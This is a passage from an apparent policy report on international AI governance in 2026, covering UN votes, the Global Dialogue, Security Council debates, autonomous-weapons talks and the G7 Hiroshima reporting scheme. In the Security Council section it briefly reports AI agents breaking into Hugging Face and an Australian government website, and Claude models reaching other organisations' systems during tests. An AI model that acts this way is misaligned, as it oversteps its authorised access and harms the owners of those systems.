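Many of those 114 must be developing countries. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so even if every vote in favour had come from the group, over 50 of its members would have opposed the draft, abstained or stayed away. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue, EconoTimes reports. Paraguay voted against. Mexico, which is not in the group, voted in favour but asked governments to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a real part in setting the rules.

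Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, described the supporters as countries that did not want a few states and corporations to dictate their digital future. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by Russian state media, he accused Western governments of using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development aid. As many members abstained or stayed away as voted no, which doesn't fit his picture of a Western minority opposing everyone else.

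The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December and does not appear to have voted by 5 December. It will probably approve the text, as it does most committee drafts.

### Why the EU opposed it

The EU may have opposed the draft because of its content, its sponsor or the way Russia had proceeded. Ireland, speaking for the EU, gave procedural reasons. It said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. This was probably the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus. Only the United States seems to have objected chiefly to the content, saying that the draft favoured some technologies and approaches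 over others.

The EU had little reason to object to most of the content, since it had welcomed the panel and the Dialogue in 2025 and had asked for a Dialogue built on human rights. It also doesn't generally object to the committee's work on digital technology. In November 2025, only Argentina and the United States voted against a committee text on information technology and sustainable development, and only Israel abstained, according to United Nations records. But if Chumakov is right that technology sharing was in dispute, governments also disagreed somewhat about substance. Western governments usually insist that any sharing of technology by companies be voluntary.

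Russia's sponsorship, with North Korea as a partner during the war in Ukraine, must have made compromise less attractive, but it was probably not enough by itself to produce a vote against. On the day the Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue, it also passed a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics that Russia dominates. Only the United States voted against that text, so European governments at most abstained or stayed away. The comparison is loose, however, because the text was routine and Tajikistan introduced it.

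The evidence therefore best supports a procedural explanation for the EU's vote against the text, though diplomats often give procedural reasons to avoid discussing the real ones. If a member of the Group of 77 brought a similar text after the 2027 review and the EU still voted against it, the EU would appear to object to the substance.

### Other votes with the United States in opposition

The Second Committee also held recorded votes on nine of 12 other drafts that week, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026). The number of votes against the Russian text stands out.

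The Assembly's declaration on pandemics, adopted on 12 October 2026, is a useful comparison. Governments had planned to approve it by consensus in September, but the United States and a few others objected. It passed by 153 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States in voting against it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus* (2026).

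| Text | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes for or against | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325, which created the panel and the Dialogue (August 2025) | Consensus | – | – | – | – |
| Appointment of the panel's members (February 2026) | 117 | 2 | 2 | 98% | 61% |
| Pandemic declaration (October 2026) | 153 | 3 | 2 | 98% | 79% |
| Russian AI draft, in committee (November 2026) | 79 | 57 | 47 | 58% | 41% |

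The United States opposed the last three of these texts. Almost no other countries joined it in opposing the panel and the pandemic declaration. The Russian draft did much worse because Europe and other American allies also opposed it. Assuming all 27 EU members voted against the draft, their support would have changed the result to 106 to 30, well over two thirds of the votes and a majority of the membership. So a text on AI can do well at the UN without the United States, but it needs both the Europeans and most of the Group of 77.

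A large majority doesn't settle the hard part of a negotiation, though. The pandemic declaration is not legally binding, and it welcomes a World Health Organization treaty that governments still cannot sign. Developing countries have not agreed with the United States and some rich European countries on an annex that would give countries a share of the vaccines and treatments developed from the samples of dangerous germs they provide. The argument about access to AI is similar, because companies in rich countries also hold most of what developing countries want. Judging by the 153 votes, governments could agree on a general AI text fairly easily and then get stuck on who pays for computing power.

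### Is the Dialogue only talk?

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, think the Dialogue lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They argue that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms under discussion, so another forum for describing them adds little. They also object that speakers rarely named the companies and governments responsible, and that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion. The mandate excludes warfare but covers surveillance by civilian agencies, so participants chose to say little about the latter.

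They are right that the Dialogue cannot enforce anything. Giving it that power would require a treaty, which the United States would almost certainly refuse to join. Their proposals for mandatory disclosures by AI companies and enforceable red lines would face the same obstacle. More practically, they also suggest that the Dialogue help regulators with tools such as purchasing standards and incident-reporting systems. A government can write disclosure rules into its own contracts without US agreement, and a model contract from the UN would save a small country a good deal of work.

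The main argument for the Dialogue is that many governments have no other forum for discussing AI governance. More than a hundred countries took no part in the smaller groups that wrote the main AI principles, and in Geneva their ministers could question the scientists and compare laws. López remembered a delegate from a small country saying, "We are here not to be a footnote." Participants at a private discussion that Brookings held in July were fairly positive about the Dialogue. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, though others found it abstract.

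The legal scholars at EJIL: Talk! offer a better reason for optimism. They doubt that governments will agree on human rights or basic principles of governance, but they think that access to AI, together with the ability to set conditions on it, fits the UN's development work and could produce real commitments. If so, the Dialogue will be most useful on access rather than severe risk. But the two are connected, because a country that gains the staff and computers to use AI well is also better able to test it.

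Attending also takes staff time. The Geneva meeting was one of several on AI within about six weeks, and a government with two AI specialists cannot send them to every one. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at a workshop after the Dialogue complained that UN forums are not transparent about how outside contributions affect the results. The co-chairs could fix this at almost no cost, and make the trip more worthwhile, by explaining what they do with the advice they receive.

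A yearly two-day meeting seems worth having even if it only helps officials learn from each other. It has not yet done anything measurable for AI safety, and governments that care about severe risk would be unwise to wait for it.

### New York in May 2027

The second Dialogue will be held on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. Its co-chairs are Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. South Korea hosted the 2024 summit at which ministers began to discuss thresholds for severe risk, so Cha's government has experience with the subject. The panel's next annual report should be ready before the Dialogue.

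The new co-chairs have a harder job than López and Tammsaar did, because this time governments are supposed to agree on the "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance that the co-chairs consult them on. Governments are most likely to agree on capacity-building and protecting children. A voluntary system for reporting serious AI incidents would do more for safety, and the case for it is stronger than it was in Geneva, because the panel has since explained why no single country sees enough incidents to spot new patterns. The November vote has made the consultations more awkward, because the governments that need to agree in May have just divided over a text whose content most of them could probably have accepted.

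Attendance may be a problem too. Before the Geneva meeting, the Group of 77 asked for travel support for developing countries (*Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026), and Zambia's abstention shows that the issue persists. Nearly every state has diplomats in New York, but its AI specialists usually work in its own capital and would need a plane ticket and an American visa. The civil-society coalitions have asked the UN to help participants obtain visas. The United States could therefore affect who attends a meeting it doesn't much want, without openly opposing it.

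Governments have so far authorised only this one further meeting, as participants in the Brookings discussion pointed out. For the Dialogue to continue after May, governments will have to renew it when they review the Compact.

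## What can the UN do about AI as a threat to peace and security?

The Security Council has the legal power to order every government to control dangerous AI systems, but so far it has only discussed them. It has held at least four formal meetings on AI since 2023. At the most recent, in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for safeguards. The United States and Russia, which can each veto any binding measure, rejected international controls. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons have got slightly further. In November 2026, after 13 years, governments agreed to draft rules, though they have not decided whether the rules will be legally binding.

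### Four meetings since 2023

| Date | Council's number | Convened by | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | 9381st | United Kingdom | AI's opportunities and risks for peace and security |
| 19 December 2024 | 9821st | United States | AI in general |
| 24 September 2025 | 10005th | South Korea | AI in general, in an open debate |
| 23 September 2026 | 10228th | France | Safety risks of frontier AI, including loss of control |

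Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, lists the official records of the first two meetings in its *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The third number comes from the United Nations' transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), and the fourth from the Council's schedule, as cited in Red Star News' *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026). Press counts are less reliable. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) calls the French meeting the Council's second on AI, a mistake that is easy to make because AI has no separate agenda item and the Council discusses it under "maintenance of international peace and security".

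Council members have also met informally. Albania and the United Arab Emirates hosted a session on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea hosted one on trustworthy AI in April 2025. On 2 September 2026 members discussed using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts, and in November they heard from Microsoft about hacking.

Each formal meeting was an initiative of the country then holding the Council's presidency, which rotates monthly. The meetings therefore show that several governments care about AI, but not that the Council is close to acting. The American position has also changed. The Biden administration convened the December 2024 meeting, but nine months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI at the next one.

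The Security Council came closest to a decision in October 2024, with a statement drafted by Switzerland in which members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. They have done little to keep that promise. *Aware but Unwired*, from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that the Council still lacks a regular source of technical advice on AI.

### The meeting of 23 September 2026

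France called the meeting because of the summer's accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests, according to Stanciuc. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wrote that it would be naive to think governments knew of every incident. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

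The Australian case is closer to the Council's usual work than the Hugging Face case, because the victim was a state. If a foreign spy had done the same thing, Australia would have had an obvious government to complain to.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific requests. According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), he asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what a model can do, and to set common standards for testing, misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Both also warned against letting one company or country hold too much of AI's power. Neither appears to have proposed a particular resolution.

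Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that his company had used AI to defend itself. Reuters reported that the company had chosen a Chinese model because comparable American ones had more restrictions. This makes it hard to set a simple rule on safeguards, because restrictions meant to stop attackers may also prevent victims from using a model to defend themselves.

Yoshua Bengio was harsher on the companies, which he said had admitted to catastrophic risks without offering convincing technical solutions. He also rejected their complaint that competition traps them: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He acknowledged that many people see the companies' warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. That confirmation settles most doubts about the summer's accidents, but governments cannot learn from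 it how likely a catastrophe is.

*DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developer would speak, and Zhang added Moonshot, another Chinese developer. Neither appears to have done so. Xinhua, which had good reason to mention a Chinese company, named only Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue as invited speakers. The Council therefore heard about the dangers of frontier AI from American companies and an outside scientist, but apparently not from any developer in China, the other leading country in AI.

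### How the permanent members replied

The five permanent members departed from their usual split, in which the three Western powers oppose Russia and China. France and Britain wanted international rules. For France, Barrot compared AI to nuclear technology and urged countries to write rules together within the UN. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the company heads were right to ask for help and promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

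The United States and Russia took the other side. Kratsios said that worries about control did not justify pausing AI's development or constraining it with a new global structure. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes him as adding that discussion at the UN "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xinhua reported that Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that people must keep control of AI, but said that each state should decide on the controls for itself.

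China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for cooperation and equal attention to development and security. He also warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted public oversight of technology companies, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China's language was closer to France's than to Russia's, but its general support for oversight did not commit it to any particular rule.

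The Council does not appear to have adopted anything. Barrot later called the meeting the first stage of an effort that would take time but was irreversible. "Irreversible" seems optimistic, since a later president of the Council can choose another subject.

### What the Council could do in law

France made the legal argument that AI gives more people the expertise to carry out cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which already concern the Security Council. Not every member accepts that the Council should lead on AI. Russia has worried about pre-empting other UN talks, according to Security Council Report, and some members prefer the General Assembly. But the UN Charter gives the Council a wide choice of measures.

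| Measure | Legal effect | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a meeting | None | No single member, because the veto does not cover procedure |
| Issue a president's statement | Political, in nearly all cases | Any of the 15 members |
| Find a threat to the peace | Allows the Council to give orders | Any permanent member |
| Order governments to pass laws | Binding on all UN members | Any permanent member |
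| Impose sanctions | Binding on all UN members | Any permanent member |

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. In 2014 the Security Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was one, although no government or armed group had caused it. The Council could make the same finding about AI agents that nobody can stop, without first proving who was to blame. This partly answers the Center on International Cooperation's concern that the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors. However, the Council mostly asked for help in the Ebola resolution, and a finding that led to orders would be much more contentious.

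The nearest precedent for such orders is resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004. A few months earlier, investigators had exposed the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council did not stop at punishing the network. Under resolution 1540, every government must:

- refuse support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
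- pass and enforce laws against their making, acquiring or using such weapons, or helping others to do so
- secure related materials and control their export

The Council also set up a committee of its members and asked each government to report to it within six months.

An AI resolution on this model could oblige governments to stop developers from releasing systems that give substantial help with biological weapons. It could also require developers to report serious accidents to their governments, which would then report to a committee. The UN would not need its own inspectors or a licensing office. Each government would write its own laws, so the model fits the American and Russian preference for national control better than a global regulator would. But the United States would still have to accept an international duty to regulate its companies.

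A narrower resolution would be easier to pass. All five permanent members have an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen, and Trump offered in 2025 to lead an AI-based effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention. Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem, because it requires every country to outlaw helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon, whether or not the help involves a chatbot. The resolution's committee could probably ask governments how their laws deal with AI, if none of its members objected.

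Resolution 1540 also has weaknesses that an AI version would share. Governments must take "appropriate" and "effective" measures, but the Council did not define either word or set a penalty for failure. Many first reports were late, and some countries' laws still have gaps more than 20 years later. Some governments complained in 2004 that 15 states were making law for all the others. That complaint would be stronger for AI, since many developing countries want more access to the technology and would suspect that a security rule was a way to restrict it.

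### The veto

The United States could veto measures aimed at an American company. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on enforcement. China could do the same for its own developers, and France, the United Kingdom and Russia also have developers to protect, including Mistral in Paris, Google DeepMind in London and Sber in Moscow. Sanctions would therefore fall mainly on developers in countries without a powerful ally, which would be unfair.

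Since 2022 the General Assembly has held a debate whenever a permanent member uses its veto. If the United States vetoed a resolution on AI, it would have to explain itself to 192 other governments. Embarrassment alone would probably not change its position, since it has explained its vetoes over the war in Gaza several times without changing its position there.

A shared shock might move the Security Council to act. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Council unanimously ordered every country to criminalise the financing of terrorism. An AI disaster that hurt the permanent members could produce a similar resolution just as fast. But if the disaster were a loss of control over AI, rules written afterwards might come too late. Governments that want such a resolution could draft it now, so that diplomats do not have to write a complicated law in two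 weeks.

The Center on International Cooperation recommends more modest steps that use the Council's existing tools. For example, members could hold regular briefings on AI and have the experts who monitor sanctions check whether AI is being used to evade them. The briefings are the easiest step, since no permanent member can veto them. The Scientific Panel could give the briefings on misuse by criminals and on loss of control.

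### The Assembly and military AI

The panel and the Global Dialogue cannot deal with military AI, so governments discuss it mainly in the Assembly's First Committee and at weapons talks in Geneva. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that can select and attack a target without further human action.

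A year later the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, drafted by the Netherlands and South Korea. According to Security Council Report, the resolution affirmed that the Charter, the laws of war and human rights law apply when armies use AI, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on uses beyond autonomous weapons. In 2025 the First Committee approved two drafts over American and Russian opposition. The draft on AI in the command of nuclear weapons received less support than the other. The nuclear powers prefer to make their own commitments on that subject.

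On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another resolution on AI weapons (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). That is 84% of the UN's membership and more than twice the number that supported Russia's text on civilian AI a month later. But countries draft the rules in a forum that decides by consensus, so the majority cannot outvote those who object.

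### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

That forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. They agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and set up a group of experts in 2016. At their review conference on 16 November 2026, they had to decide what the experts should do next.

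Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding treaty. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable. The United States wanted a longer process with a non-binding result, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

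| | Timetable | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Group of seven | Draft protocol in 2027, after 25 days of talks | Yes |
| Schialer | Draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks each year | Yes |
| United States | Five years | No |
| Decision of 21 November | Two years for the experts to draw up a text | Undecided |

Russia also resisted binding rules, and an all-night session failed to overcome its objections. The conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarised a Guardian report. At the midpoint of the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

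Some reporters called the result a collapse and others an advance, and both descriptions have some basis. Supporters of a treaty failed to get a mandate for one, but the experts now have to produce a text by a deadline. The United States got the option of a non-binding result but lost its five-year timetable. Russia gave up less, because it can use the consensus rule again when the experts decide on the text and its legal status.

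Even if everything goes well, binding rules are years away. The experts should finish in late 2028, and the convention's parties would then have to adopt the text. A new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it. The protocol on blinding lasers took almost three years from adoption to entry into force. At the same pace, a protocol on autonomous weapons would take effect in about 2031, 18 years after the talks began, and would bind only the countries that joined.

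### Thirteen years as evidence of the UN's speed

The talks began nine years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In August 2026 a Russian drone apparently chose a target by itself and killed three Ukrainians, Kentaro Toyama, a professor of information technology, told Borenstein and Peltz. So diplomats are still drafting rules for weapons that armies may already be using. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, blames this kind of delay on UN procedures that date from the age of telegrams.

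Slow procedures are part of the explanation, but the same forum has moved quickly before. Its parties banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before any army had used them widely and a few weeks after the United States renounced them. The Security Council took 17 days to issue its order on terrorist financing, and the Assembly set up the Scientific Panel within a year of promising it. In each case, the most powerful governments wanted or accepted the result. Russia and the United States want autonomous weapons and have been able to delay the talks for as long as they like.

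This is a bad sign for rules on frontier AI. The United States and China want the most capable models for both economic and military reasons, probably more than any army wanted blinding lasers. If the UN tried to write binding limits by consensus, a reasonable guess is that governments could talk for 13 years before they started drafting. The comparison is less useful for reporting rules or common tests, which would require the leading countries to give up much less.

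### Norms without a treaty

Supporters of the UN's slower work reply that norms can influence governments before any treaty exists. The Center on International Cooperation bases its version of this argument on customary international law, which binds states without a treaty if they generally follow a practice and believe that the law requires it. When governments repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates and Assembly resolutions, they add to the evidence of that belief and make the idea more embarrassing to oppose.

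The language of human control has spread. Russia endorsed human control of AI at the Council in September, and Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in November to keep humans involved in military decisions. But customary international law also requires governments to behave accordingly, and the war in Ukraine suggests that armies are giving their weapons more autonomy. A state that persistently objects while a custom is forming can also exempt itself from it, and the two countries that resisted binding rules in Geneva have been careful to record their objections.

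The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a fair test of whether a treaty can put political pressure on states that haven't joined it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but for years the American government bought no new mines and hardly used any. But Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, the United States supplied some to the Ukrainian army in 2024, and five European countries near Russia then left the treaty. Norms seem to work best on governments that have little to gain from breaking them.

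For frontier AI, this favours norms that the leading countries would also find useful. One such norm would be to warn a government promptly when a foreign company's AI agent has entered its systems. Australia did not learn of the OpenAI agent until months afterwards, according to The News International. The General Assembly could recommend such warnings by majority vote, and the United States would have reason to support them if the next agent came from a Chinese laboratory.

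## What do the G7 and Council of Europe efforts require?

The G7 and the Council of Europe have each produced a detailed text on AI, but neither has yet placed a binding duty on an AI company. Through the Hiroshima Process, the G7 asks developers to follow a voluntary code and publish yearly reports on how they manage risks. A company that breaks the code risks some embarrassment and the loss of its listing on a website. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention is a treaty that would oblige governments to assess the risks of AI systems and let people complain about those systems. It is not in force, because only the European Union has ratified it. The United States endorsed the code and signed the treaty before Trump returned to office. It still supports the code but seems to have taken no further action on the treaty.

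### How the Hiroshima Process began

The leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) started the process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They could build on principles the OECD had agreed in 2019, which say that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights, and be transparent, secure and safe, and that somebody should be accountable for it. The G20 adopted these principles the same year, so China has endorsed them too. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. These principles are sensible but give engineers little practical guidance.

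On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct. Both have the same 11 points, which the code explains in more detail. That December, ministers adopted a wider package that included a version of the principles for everyone who builds or uses advanced AI, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a chronology by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research group.

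### What the code asks of developers

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to organisations that build the most advanced models. Four of its 11 actions directly concern safety. Developers should look for risks and reduce them before and after release, watch for misuse once the system is in use, share information about incidents, and protect their models from theft, including by their own staff.

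Under six more actions, developers are asked for public reports on what a system can and cannot do, a published risk policy, labels on AI-generated content, safety research, technical standards, and care with personal data and copyright. The remaining action is to apply AI to problems such as climate change and health, which is worthwhile but has little to do with safety.

The first action lists dangers that deserve developers' attention, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The General Assembly's two resolutions on AI contain nothing so specific. The list remains relevant, though G7 officials wrote it almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

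The G7 code sets no limit on risk. The guiding principles tell organisations not to build or deploy systems that pose "substantial risks" to safety, but each company decides what counts as substantial. A developer could find that its model helps people make pathogens, reduce the danger a little, release the model and still claim to have followed the code.

### The OECD's 39 questions

In March 2024 G7 ministers asked for a way to monitor the code, and the OECD designed a questionnaire. Twenty organisations in ten countries tried it that summer, and the OECD opened it to others in February 2025. The questionnaire's first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections.

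| Section | Questions | An example, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 8 | How does the company test whether a model is ready to leave development? |
| Managing risks and security | 8 | How does it restrict access to unreleased model weights? |
| Transparency | 5 | Does it publish its models' limitations and test results? |
| Governance and incidents | 8 | Does it report incidents to the public? |
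| Marking AI content | 2 | Can users tell when they are dealing with an AI system? |
| Research and investment | 4 | What safety research does it support? |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Does it have projects that support the UN's development goals? |

Most questions are open-ended. A company must answer all of them, though several of the first reports answered some with "not applicable".

The questionnaire is weaker than the code on severe risk. None of its 39 questions mentions biological weapons, hacking by AI systems or models that copy themselves. The first question asks how a company classifies risks, so a developer can choose whether to mention these dangers. No question asks directly which test result would make the company withhold a model, although ministers had discussed such thresholds in Seoul.

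According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a company can complete the form in about three to four hours if it has the information to hand. A large developer can probably fill it in by copying from documents it has already published.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. The new version covers AI agents, and companies now answer different questions depending on whether they build models, build applications or only use them. The OECD aimed it particularly at small and medium-sized companies. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, calls version 2.0 an improvement but warns that a company could still describe its risk management without naming any risk it faces.

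### Who has reported

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 of them in 2025 and 35 in 2026. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, it appears, Google reported in both years, so the scheme reaches most of the leading American developers. Meta and xAI have never reported, although they could have.

Chinese developers are not eligible for the scheme. A company must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions, so governments learn nothing about DeepSeek or Moonshot from the scheme.

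The rest of the list includes Fujitsu, the Paris metro operator RATP and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, because the OECD accepts reports from organisations that use advanced AI but don't develop it. French organisations filed no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, more than those of any other country, probably because France held the G7 presidency in 2026. But a report from a marketplace for freelancers adds little to what governments know about frontier AI, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how well the scheme is working.

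More than 50 organisations pledged in May 2026 to report under the new version, and about 20 had done so by the end of November. Amazon and Mistral were among those that had not.

### What readers found in the reports

The first analysis, the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, summarises the first 20 reports. According to the summary, developers of highly capable models had set thresholds that trigger extra safeguards, but few companies had adopted watermarks or similar tools. Some participants said that writing the report had improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and managers, which may be the scheme's most reliable benefit. The OECD, which was reviewing its own scheme, called the exercise "a quiet but significant revolution".

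An outside review, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. It drew on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people in the field, and interviews with some of those who had designed or used the scheme. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. A reader comparing two developers' safety tests would often have found a general policy in one report and a list of links in the other.

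Bogen and colleagues found most answers high-level and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most did not separate current practices from plans. The developers of the largest models, which had the most staff to answer the questions, sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and pointed to their published policies instead. The form was partly at fault, because questions beginning "Does your organization" encouraged companies to confirm that they had a policy without describing it.

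The study has a possible conflict of interest. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, which published it, and one of its writers had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it came out. But some of the study's criticism is aimed at those companies, so there is little sign that the donations softened it.

*Unmitigated?* proposes that companies report against a fixed list of controls and state which risk each control addresses. The American standards agency NIST already has a list of 72 practices that could be used for this. Readers could then see at once if a company had no safeguard against, say, the theft of its model.

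Companies would probably resist anything resembling a ranking. Those in the first round told the OECD that ranking could penalise honesty, which is a fair concern because a company that admits to failing a test looks worse than one that never ran it. But the OECD could ask every frontier developer the same questions about biological weapons and loss of control without scoring them.

### What happens to a company that does not comply

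The OECD checks that the company is from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. The company itself attests that its answers are true, and the OECD does not verify this.

A company that commits to the code and submits a report appears on a public list under the process's brand. According to the OECD, the company may lose this listing if it proves ineligible, goes more than a year without a new report, ignores a request for more information, gives false answers, or acts against its own report. Losing the listing is the only penalty in the scheme. The OECD has no inspectors, so evidence of a false answer would have to come from journalists, regulators or the company's own staff.

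Even the yearly deadline is not strictly enforced. By the end of November 2026, nine of the organisations that reported in 2025, including SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Amazon, had gone more than a year without a new report, and the OECD was still displaying their old ones.

In June 2025 CAIDP told the G7 that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity to protect human rights, and asked for enforceable rules. The criticism has merit, but there are three partial replies.

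A public report has some legal weight even though it is voluntary. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and a false statement about safety could be evidence of deception. This risk probably explains why companies write so vaguely, since a vague statement is hard to prove false.

Business customers can use the reports too. A hospital choosing between two models can ask each supplier to confirm in a contract what it told the OECD, and can sue a supplier that breaks the contract. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI.

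The third reply is that someone else might check the companies' reports. In May 2026 the G7's digital ministers said that France would start discussions with the OECD and members of the network of AI institutes, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. The institutes already test some of the models that the reports cover. If they could compare a developer's report with their own results, the scheme would become much more useful. They do not have this role yet, and a government that needs to know whether a model is dangerous should not rely on the reports.

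### The summits of 2025 and 2026

The G7 has kept the Hiroshima Process going, but its leaders have focused more on getting people to use AI. At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, they agreed on a roadmap for AI adoption, in which they planned to use the process "to foster trust". In Montréal that December, their ministers expressed only weak support for the process, recording an "interest in its continued uptake".

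The G7's digital ministers were more positive in May 2026, when they commended the revised questionnaire and called it a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for aligning different ways of assessing AI risk. The American government joined this praise, although its 2025 action plan had criticised the G7 for favouring burdensome rules. The two positions are fairly consistent, because the scheme is voluntary and American companies already take part.

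Frontier AI got more attention at the leaders' summit in Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026. The G7 Research Group reported that the chief executives of several AI companies joined a working session for the first time. The leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

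The access scheme could matter more than the code of conduct. It could let a bank in Milan use the best American model to find security flaws in its own software, which no report to the OECD would do. But the American government and American companies would decide who is trusted with access, so the scheme would also make the other six countries more dependent on both.

### The Hiroshima Process Friends Group

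Japan set up the Friends Group in May 2024 for countries that support the "spirit" of the process. In October 2025 its members were 57 countries and the EU, according to the *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The members included the United States, India, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, but not China. Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria were the only African members.

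By March 2026 the group had grown to 66 members, including the EU. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports that 34 of them attended the group's Tokyo meeting that month, with Brazil as an observer. The group adopted an action plan of voluntary steps for the coming year, and the World Bank announced an academy to train people in developing countries.

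Countries in the G7's Friends Group do not have to regulate anything. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 member countries whose organisations were, or might be, ineligible to report under the OECD scheme, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. The G7 could easily fix this by letting organisations in every Friends Group country report, which would bring in developers in the Gulf as well as in California.

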